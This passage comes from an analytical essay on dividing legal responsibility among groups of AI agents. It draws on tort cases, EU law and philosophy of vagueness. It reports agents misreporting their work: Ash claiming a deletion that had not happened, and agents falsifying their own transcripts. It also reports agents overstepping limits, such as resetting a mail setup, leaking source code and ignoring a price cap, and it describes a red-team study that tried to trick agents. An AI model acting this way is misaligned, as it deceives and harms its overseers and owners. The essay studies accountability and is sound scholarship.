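| Did the agent that wrote the draft have the cap? | Yes, and it ignored it | No, because nobody passed it on |
| Did the agent that checked the draft have the cap? | No | Yes, and it approved the draft anyway |
| Did a different agent check the offer? | Yes | No |
| What was the drafting firm's part? | It ran half of a careless agent | It was a supplier that lacked a key fact |

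The insurer would probably prefer the grouping in the middle column, because it could then ask the drafting firm to share the loss, while the firm would prefer the other grouping.

Reid and colleagues recommend separating duties, as human organizations do, so that nobody can both start and approve an important action. Suppose the insurer's policy requires a different agent to check every offer above $20,000. The insurer complied with the policy if the planner and drafter are the same agent, but broke it if the planner and checker are the same agent.

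Nian and colleagues prove that if a log lacks a field that a policy depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents complied, however many events it contains. No entry is missing from the insurer's log, but the insurer's policy does not define "a different agent". The insurer could require the checker to run on a different model and to have a different person responsible for it. Under that requirement, the insurer would have broken its own policy in this case under either grouping.

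### A damaged mailbox with five possible culprits

The insurer's record is much tidier than the ones investigators get. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to trick or break six agents. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with lasting memory, an email account, and access to the chat service Discord. Some ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5. The eleven case studies show that certain failures can happen, but do not measure how often.

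In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash emailed it a made-up secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its email setup instead, and did so after the researcher approved twice. Ash lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, and had to reinstall the setup by hand.

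The paper lists five candidates for the fault:

- the researcher who made the request
- the agent that carried it out
- the owner who had not set up access controls
- the developers of the agent software, who gave it unrestricted access to the machine
- the company that trained the model

The paper does not choose between them. Its discussion section also says that Ash deleted the owner's "entire mail server", while the detailed account of the case describes only a local reset. Anyone estimating the damage would need to know which is right.

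The agent's boundary was clear in this case, because there was one agent with one owner and the researchers had the whole conversation. The case is closer to Thompson's problem of many hands, and it suggests that responsibility can stay disputed even when the unit is clear and the record is good.

Another case does involve the boundary between agents. An agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. A log with an ID for each instance would have settled the question by showing that there was only one.

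### Who answers along a chain of delegation

Several proposals go further by trying to record responsibility as work is handed on. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* proposes "delegated attribution", which would record what each agent was asked to do, the limits of its mandate, and which part of the result it produced. The paper states that this record supplies evidence but does not assign responsibility. It adds that a strict-liability rule, under which fault is irrelevant, would not need the mandate details. The proposal is analytical, and nobody has reported building it.

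*RAILS* (2026) proposes a clearing system for purchases by AI agents in which the two parties to each handoff would sign a new obligation. In its example, an orchestrator passes a booking to a broker agent, which passes it to a carrier agent that exceeds the price ceiling. The signed chain would show who accepted which terms, and the system would grade each agent on its own work and its choice of delegate.

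*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "liability firebreaks", points in a long delegation chain where an agent would have to either take full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask a human for new authority. A firebreak between two companies would work well, because their contract would say who pays however the agents are grouped. A firebreak between two copies of an agent run by the same company would only have the company insuring itself, because the copy that takes on the liability has no money of its own.

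*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares a supervisor agent to an employer who cannot fully observe a worker, a problem from economics. The supervisor cannot see everything in its sub-agents' context windows, read their goals from their weights, or rely on seeing their reasoning. The sub-agents may also have goals of their own, and the paper cites experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody gave them.

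Economists usually recommend changing the incentives. For example, a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works may do better to pay a bonus for finding gold than a fixed wage. As with fines on AIs, it is less clear what would motivate a sub-agent whose run ends with its task.

For an auditor, the main lesson is that a supervisor's account of its sub-agents is weak evidence, so the log needs the sub-agents' own entries. The approach does not help decide how to group the agents, because it assumes that the supervisor and sub-agents are separate parties. If they share one goal, the supervisor may still lack information, but there is no conflict of interest for a bonus to fix.

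In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) uses promise theory, which starts from the rule that an agent can make promises only about its own behavior. Whoever receives something is therefore responsible for accepting it, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle. The planner in the insurance example would be responsible for using the draft because it could have rejected the draft.

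Taken literally, the principle also makes the farm cooperative responsible for accepting the order for 9,000 crates, which is harsh because the cooperative lost $150,000. Burgess limits this by making an agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent, but he also gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service. He concludes that with many agents there may be "no unique and logical end to a chain of responsibility", because people judge the chain by different standards.

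I think he is right that logic alone does not determine where the chain of responsibility ends. Courts settle this by convention, for instance by stopping at the owner. His theory is less useful for counting the agents in that chain. He says a cloned human would be an agent in its own right, which suggests that copies of an AI are separate agents. But he also defines an agent as any coherent embodiment of a process, and a planner, drafter and checker working together could count as one agent under that definition.

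### Who the current rules hold answerable

Anita Srinivasan, a law student, argued on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website in June 2026 that current rules assume a single agent with a known developer. According to her post and the description of the standards work in *Agents of Chaos*, the main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who answers | Agents from several providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
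| EU AI Act | The provider of an AI system and the deployer who uses it | Responsibility spreads among model, system and tool providers and the deployer, and none of them sees the whole chain |
| California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 | Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI | Defendants cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but there is no rule for dividing the liability |
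| AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US standards agency NIST announced in February 2026 | This is standards work on identity, authorization and security, and not a liability rule | Shared identity standards could help trace agents across companies |

None of them makes a group of agents answerable. In Srinivasan's example, an agent built by company X hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls one from company Z. Product liability law can hold a company responsible for assembling a faulty product from other firms' parts. But X's agent, not X itself, chose Y and Z while running.

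She says that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defense that the AI acted on its own. Under the wording she quotes, all three probably lose it, because each developed an AI system. A court would still have to divide the damages among them, which is the harder problem.

Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a log at every handoff, a standard ID that links each agent to its developer, and a rule for allocating liability across companies. She offers three versions of the last:

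- Joint and several liability, as in EU cartel law: nobody has to count the agents before the victim gets paid, though the companies may still argue about the count among themselves.
- Proportional fault: this needs a list of agents or companies before anyone can work out the shares.
- A presumption against the developer of the orchestrating agent: this is simple when one agent plainly runs the others. It is harder to apply to something like the attack on Hugging Face, where agents became coordinators along the way.

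I would make the companies jointly and severally liable to victims who never chose to deal with any of them. This rule does not depend on having logs good enough to divide the fault.

### Incomplete and false records

Logs often won't be enough to show which agent wrote a text, because operators lose data and people copy agents' output into emails and reports without recording its source. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote it. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, its score fell to between 21% and 24%, which is far too low to assign blame.

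A record can also be complete but false. Ash reported a deletion that had not happened, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote false entries into their own transcripts. Signatures help only in part because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a company's signature on a log proves that the company has committed itself to the claim, not that the action happened.

Bad inputs are hard to catch when the log records them accurately. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a fraudulent payment that should have had a risk score of 0.85 but got 0.62 because the data were out of date. The payment passes, and its record looks just like that of a safe one. The paper also warns that a model can invent a reason for its action afterward, so a log of stated reasons needs support from something the model cannot make up, such as the result of an automatic permission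 check.

Even with an accurate and complete log, the reader has to decide which recorded actions belong to the same responsible unit. Reid and colleagues mention a version of this problem in testing, where the boundary of the system under test is hard to define because agents and the links between them change during use.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on a standard division of accountability into three phases: an account, a debate about it and a judgment. A log serves mostly as the account. An instance cannot answer questions about its run after the run has ended, so the operator has to answer them, and the operator often benefits from grouping the instances one way rather than another. An auditor could therefore ask operators to declare before deployment which instances they treat as one agent, and later compare the declaration with the folders, credentials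 and instructions that the instances shared according to the log.

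## Spreading responsibility over several candidate groupings, or fixing it on what they share

Even a complete log and an honest declaration from the operator can leave two or three plausible ways to group AI instances into agents. A court could choose one by a rule, such as counting all the instances under one account as one agent. It could also use all the groupings, either by averaging the shares of responsibility each would produce or by assigning responsibility only to what they have in common. Tort law offers some guidance, because judges have long had to award damages without knowing which of several people did the harm.

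### Two hunters and two hundred drug makers

On November 20, 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. A bird flew up between Summers and the other two, and both men fired toward him from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury was the main factor in the damages, and the pellet that caused it came from one gun, but nobody could establish whose.

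A plaintiff normally has to prove which defendant caused the injury, and Summers could not. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the two hunters. Because both had been negligent, each had to prove that he had not caused the injury, and if neither could, each was liable for the full damages. The court reasoned that if one hunter could escape liability for lack of proof, so could the other, and Summers would get nothing. The hunters' liability was joint and several, like that of the Akzo Nobel companies for their fine, and they could decide afterward how to divide the damages between them.

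Earlier courts had reached similar results by treating hunting partners as if they had acted in concert, which amounts to grouping them. The California judges thought this stretched the idea of acting in concert. They held each man liable for all the damage whether or not the two had acted together, so the grouping did not affect the result.

The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a much larger set of suspects. Judith Sindell alleged that DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage, had given her a malignant bladder tumor. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell whose product her mother had taken. The court went through three existing theories and found that none of them fit:

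- Shifting the burden, as in the hunters' case: only five companies were before the court, so the one that had made the drug was quite possibly not among them.
- Concerted action: the companies had relied on one another's tests and marketing methods, but the court saw this as parallel or imitative conduct without a common plan.
- Industry-wide liability: a federal court had suggested this for six makers of blasting caps, almost the whole American industry, which had handed some safety work to a trade association. The drug companies were far more numerous, and the government set many of their standards.

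The reasoning about concerted action is relevant to AI because copies of a model also behave alike without agreeing to anything. A court that followed this reasoning would not treat the copies as one group just because they behave similarly.

The court then voted four to three to create market-share liability. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the product that injured the plaintiff. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. Sindell asked for $1 million in compensation, so a company with a fifth of the market would have owed about $200,000 if she had won the full amount.

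The majority argued that each company would end up paying for about as much harm as its own product had caused. Justice Richardson dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay a plaintiff it had very probably not injured. He was right about any single plaintiff, and the majority's argument works only because there were many plaintiffs.

### The twins who both had to pay

A Brazilian judge went further in March 2019, in a case described in *Multiparentalidade genética?* (Leal, 2019). A girl, represented by her mother, sued a man for child support in Cachoeira Alta, a small town in the state of Goiás. His DNA test was positive, but he denied having slept with the mother and asked the court to bring in his identical twin, whose test was also positive. Neither brother would accept paternity, so Judge Filipe Luis Peruca declared both of them to be the father.

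Peruca found that the brothers had long used each other's names to attract women and hide affairs, and he refused to let their bad faith defeat the girl's claim. Brazil's highest court had ruled in 2016 that a child could have both a biological father and a different father who had raised her, and Peruca extended this by analogy to two genetic ties. Each brother had to pay 30% of the minimum wage, which was 998 reais (about $262) a month (Business Standard, 2019). The girl therefore received two payments of about 300 reais, whereas Summers could collect his damages only once. Accounts differ on whether each brother had to cover half of her school and medical costs, as Leal's wording suggests, or they had to cover half between them, as the Star-Advertiser's *Who's the daddy?* reports.

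One of the twins was the father, and better evidence might have identified him. According to *Quem é o pai?*, a Brazilian study of the ruling, an existing DNA test can tell identical twins apart. Arbel and colleagues cite the ruling in a footnote as a sign that their story of Anna and Betty, twins nobody can tell apart, is less far-fetched than it sounds.

The Boston College Law Review's *BCLR February 2021 Issue* (2021) summarizes the usual defense of making a whole group liable, which is that members will watch one another, take precautions and identify the wrongdoer. Dillbary (2021) argues in *The Case Against Collective Liability* that group liability can instead lead people who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie or plot with others to lie. AI copies might be even worse informants if, like the second version of Anna and Betty, they do not mind which of them takes the blame.

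The harm to the innocent is clearest in criminal law. In *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, Dillbary and Miceli (2025) note that when the evidence shows that one of a few suspects is guilty, society has to choose whether to punish all, some or none of them. They discuss a 1999 rape in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in which DNA evidence pointed to identical twins. Both denied involvement, and it was impossible to determine conclusively which one was guilty. Convicting both would have meant knowingly convicting one man of his brother's crime. Making a man pay support for his niece is a much smaller injustice, which may be why a civil court could accept it.

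### Several businesses liable for one product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. Whichever business pays can then pursue the others under national law, except that a manufacturer cannot recover from a small software supplier if it has waived that right by contract.

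Here, each business is liable on a separate ground, so no one has to determine which of them caused the harm. The manufacturer is liable for the finished product, and the maker of a defective component is liable for that component. To make proof easier for the claimant, a court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it.

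The definition of a component raises the boundary question again. Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer is responsible for components that it integrated or connected, or that it authorized or allowed someone else to connect. If an orchestrator hires an outside forecaster halfway through a task, it is unclear whether the orchestrator's manufacturer allowed the connection. The farm cooperative in the strawberry case could not use the directive anyway, because the directive protects only natural persons, and only against injury and damage to data or property that they do not use purely for work.

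### How an unsettled grouping differs from a missing culprit

In the hunters', DES and twins cases, one particular gun fired the pellet, one company made the drug, and one twin was the father, but the judges did not know which. When two groupings fit a complete log equally well, there is no such fact to find, so some of the reasoning in those cases does not carry over.

Shifting the burden of proof lets a defendant avoid liability by proving that it did not cause the harm, as one company did by showing that it started making DES too late to be responsible. Suppose that the planner P, drafter D and checker C belong to different companies, and that {P, D} and {P, C} tie as candidates for the responsible agent. A court could require the checker's owner to prove that the checker was not part of the agent, but no evidence could prove it.

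Market shares were also fair because each DES company had caused some definite amount of harm, and its payments would approach that amount over many cases. If it is indeterminate whether the checker was part of the agent, there is no true amount for the checker's payments to approach.

The strongest argument in the California cases does carry over. The argument is that negligent defendants should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, and it does not depend on a hidden fact. It does require the defendants to have been negligent, but a court can often establish that without grouping the agents at all. For example, whether OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July 2026 was careless does not depend on how many agents then attacked Hugging Face.

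### Averaging the groupings, or keeping what they share

The ensemble rule averages each agent's share of responsibility across all the candidate groupings. The shared-core rule holds an agent responsible only if it belongs to the responsible group under every candidate grouping. Neither rule is settled law. Both are reconstructions that extend the tort cases above and some philosophical work on vagueness to the grouping of agents.

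One test is the insurer's flooded-kitchen claim, in which the planner knew of the $10,000 cap but sent the customer the drafting firm's $40,000 offer, and the insurer lost $30,000. Suppose the responsible agent could be either of the two pairs that tied on information per member in the three-agent example, {P, D} and {P, C}, or the whole organization, which had the highest total information. Suppose also that responsibility divides equally within a group.

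| Responsible agent | P | D | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {P, D} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {P, C} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {P, D, C} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average of all three | 4/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 |
| Average of the two pairs alone | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The planner's average, for example, is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 4/9. If all three candidates count, the drafting firm would owe the insurer 5/18 of $30,000, or $8,333. If only the pairs count, it would owe $7,500. Under the shared-core rule the firm owes nothing, because the planner is the only agent in all three groups.

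The shared-core rule gives a good result here, since the planner had the cap and sent the offer. But the rule selects the planner because it belongs to every candidate, not because of what it did. Suppose instead that the drafter had emailed the customer's bank details to a stranger without telling anyone. The three candidates would be the same, so the shared core would still be the planner, which had done nothing. Orchestrators would often be in this position, because they exchange messages with everyone and so tend to belong to every candidate.

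One fix is to count only the candidate groupings that contain the agent that acted, which leaves {P, D} and {P, D, C}. The ensemble rule then assigns 5/12 of the responsibility to each of P and D and 1/6 to C, and the shared core is P and D.

This fix discards too much, though. If the planner and the checker form one agent, the drafter is still there as an agent on its own, and on that reading it leaked the bank details alone. Leaving out {P, C} therefore removes the reading that is best for P and C. If we keep it and give D the whole share under that reading, the results are different:

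| If D acted | P | D | C | Shared core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out {P, C} | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 | P and D |
| Keep {P, C}, with D as a separate agent | 5/18 | 11/18 | 1/9 | D |

The second row seems better because it uses everything the three candidates imply. It also guarantees that the instance that acted is in the shared core, since every grouping puts that instance in some group. But when one grouping leaves that instance by itself, the shared-core rule blames only that instance. In the strawberry case, the rule blames only the ordering copy, which never received the warning.

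### Objections to both rules

In the DES case the weights came from sales figures. Equal weights for groupings are harder to justify, partly because the shares depend on whether one counts groupings or the measures used to find them. The two pairs came from one measure (information per member) and the whole organization from another (total information). If each measure gets half the weight instead of each grouping getting a third, P's share falls from 4/9 to 5/12 and D's rises from 5/18 to 7/24. Doubrovinski's idea of persistence suggests a third set of weights, based on the ranges of penalty over which the whole organization and the pairs scored highest in the three-agent example. If the pairs split the weight from their range equally, P gets about 0.41 and D about 0.29.

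These differences are smaller than they sound. If the two pairs have the same weight, P's share is 1/2 − w/6 and D's share is 1/4 + w/12, where w is the weight of the whole organization. D's share is therefore between 1/4 and 1/3, and the drafting firm owes between $7,500 and $10,000. It would probably be cheaper for the firm and the insurer to split the difference than to pay experts to argue about it. The weights matter much more if the pairs can have different weights, because the firm could then owe anything from nothing to $15,000. When two groupings tie exactly, equal weights are at least fair to both parties, but that doesn't make the weights probabilities.

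A firm can reduce its agent's share of the blame by proposing a larger candidate group. Suppose the drafter leaked the bank details, and the court averages its share over only the groups that contain it. Its shares are 1/2 and 1/3, so the average is 5/12, or about 0.42. The drafting firm then hires an expert who uses a method that groups the three agents with seven others in the same deployment as one agent. The drafter's share in that group is 1/10, which lowers its average to 0.31. On a $30,000 loss, the firm pays about $3,200 less, and the seven added agents together bear nearly a quarter of the responsibility.

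There is some evidence that people respond to this kind of opportunity. In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran laboratory experiments with more than 200 subjects who had money at stake. They found that group liability could encourage harmful behavior and lead people to act with as many fellow wrongdoers as possible. AI operators can add fellow wrongdoers much more easily than the subjects could, by starting more copies. The experiments were on people, so they do not show how AI agents themselves would respond.

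The shared-core rule has the opposite weakness. Adding a candidate grouping can never enlarge the core, and one odd grouping that leaves out the planner would remove the planner from it. Settling the list of acceptable methods before any harm occurs would help with both problems.

Sometimes the candidate groupings have no member in common. If they are {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}, nobody is responsible under the shared-core rule, while each agent gets a 1/3 share under the ensemble rule. If we know that A did it, the fuller method above solves the problem, because A is then in the responsible group on every reading. The problem remains when no single agent did it, as with the three schedulers whose changes together removed a driver's rest break. A court could then look for a shared feature instead of a shared member. For example, if all three agents run under one account, the company that pays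 for it could be held responsible.

The checker had nothing to do with the leak, yet it gets a 1/9 share solely because one reading treats all three agents as one. Its owner could repeat Justice Richardson's objection. The usual reply, that errors even out over time, does not apply because no fact makes the payment an error. For the same reason, the owner cannot show that it overpaid, and the court has no good explanation of what the payment is for.

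*Summers* suggests a limit. Both hunters had to pay because each had been negligent, no matter whose pellet hit the eye. By the same reasoning, a court could make the checker's owner pay only if the owner had been careless in some way that does not depend on the grouping, for instance by giving the checker access to files it did not need. If the owner was careful, its one-ninth share would go to the owners of the other two agents.

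### What supervaluationism adds

Both rules have counterparts in the philosophy of vague language. Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s from earlier work by Bas van Fraassen, holds that a word like "tall" has no exact cutoff but that people could make it precise in many acceptable ways, such as by drawing the line at 5 feet 11 inches or at 6 feet. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "He is tall" is true of a man of 6 feet 8, but it may be neither true nor false of a man of 5 feet 11½.

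"The responsible agent" could be a vague term of this kind, with each candidate grouping as one way of making it precise. In the insurer's case, it is then true that P belongs to the responsible agent, but neither true nor false that D does, and likewise for C. It is still true that D or C belongs, because every candidate includes at least one of them. Critics find it odd that an "or" statement can be true when neither half is.

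This odd feature is useful for dividing responsibility. P's share is 1/2 on two readings and 1/3 on the third, so on every reading P bears at least 1/3 and D and C together bear at least 1/2. Only the last 1/6 is open. Because the shared-core rule is applied to members one by one, it leaves out the half that belongs to D and C and assigns everything to P. A version closer to supervaluationism would assign 1/3 to P and 1/2 to D and C jointly. D and C would then be much like the two hunters, except that no further evidence could decide between them.

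Fine's theory also requires any acceptable way of drawing the line to respect the clear cases, so "tall" can't be defined to include a man of 5 feet. A court could likewise reject a grouping that merges two strangers' agents that never exchanged a message or shared a file. This would exclude the most self-serving groupings that expert witnesses might invent. But the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable groupings is probably vague too, just as there is no exact list of acceptable cutoffs for "tall".

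The philosopher Robert Williams argued in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) that when a choice depends on something indeterminate, a rational person should settle the matter arbitrarily for that choice, and that the decision then constrains later ones. His view counts against hedges such as the ensemble rule. A court that followed Williams would pick one grouping and keep to it.

Consistency would help, because it would stop the wholesaler from changing its count of agents to suit each harm. The arbitrary choice is harder to accept. Someone can toss a coin about her own future without wronging anyone, but a court's coin toss would decide whether the drafting firm owed $15,000 or nothing.

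Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that blame could come in degrees. He thought it plausible that a convict deserves less punishment if he now has only weak psychological connections to himself at the time of the crime. If the same holds for AI, a court could scale responsibility to how much context, memory and instruction two instances shared, without deciding whether they are one agent. The weights in the ensemble rule could then be based on that overlap, though someone would have to choose how to measure it.

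### Choosing the rule by its aim

Much of the conflict between the two rules goes away if courts use them for different purposes, as they already do with companies in a corporate group.

A court can order compensation for a victim before applying either rule. In the strawberry case, the two companies together owe $150,000 however one counts the wholesaler's instances, so a court can make them jointly and severally liable and let the cooperative collect. The rules matter when the companies divide the bill between themselves. By the Shapley shares worked out earlier, the forecasting company owes at least $50,000 and the wholesaler at least $75,000 on either count. The companies can therefore use the shared core to assign $125,000 and averaging to divide the remaining $25,000. Splitting that remainder equally brings the forecasting company's total to $62,500, which is also its average under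 the ensemble rule.

Liability shares deter carelessness only if they depend on conduct. If the drafting firm owes 5/18 of every loss because of how the agents are connected, whether or not its drafter was careful, it has little reason to improve the drafter. If the shared core is always the planner, the firm has no reason at all. Starting from the agent that acted gives the firm a stronger incentive, because the drafter's share rises to 11/18 when it leaks a file. Where one operator runs every agent, as OpenAI did, the operator is common to every candidate grouping and should bear the whole cost.

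Someone who wants to correct the organization can usually act on every candidate grouping at once. If the planner and drafter may be one agent, the insurer can stop them from sharing a folder. If the planner and checker may be one, it can move the checker to a different model. It can make both changes without deciding which grouping is right. Acting on every grouping does more damage when the correction is to shut agents down, because the insurer would lose some that had worked properly.

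Blaming someone requires more caution than any of these. It seems unfair to tell someone she did wrong when this is true on only one of several equally good ways of counting the agents. Ruiz's planner had the cap and sent the offer however the agents are counted, while Chen's drafter ignored the cap only if the drafter and planner were one agent. The drafting firm might reasonably pay part of the $30,000 under a rule both companies had accepted in advance, but the payment would not show that Chen had been careless.
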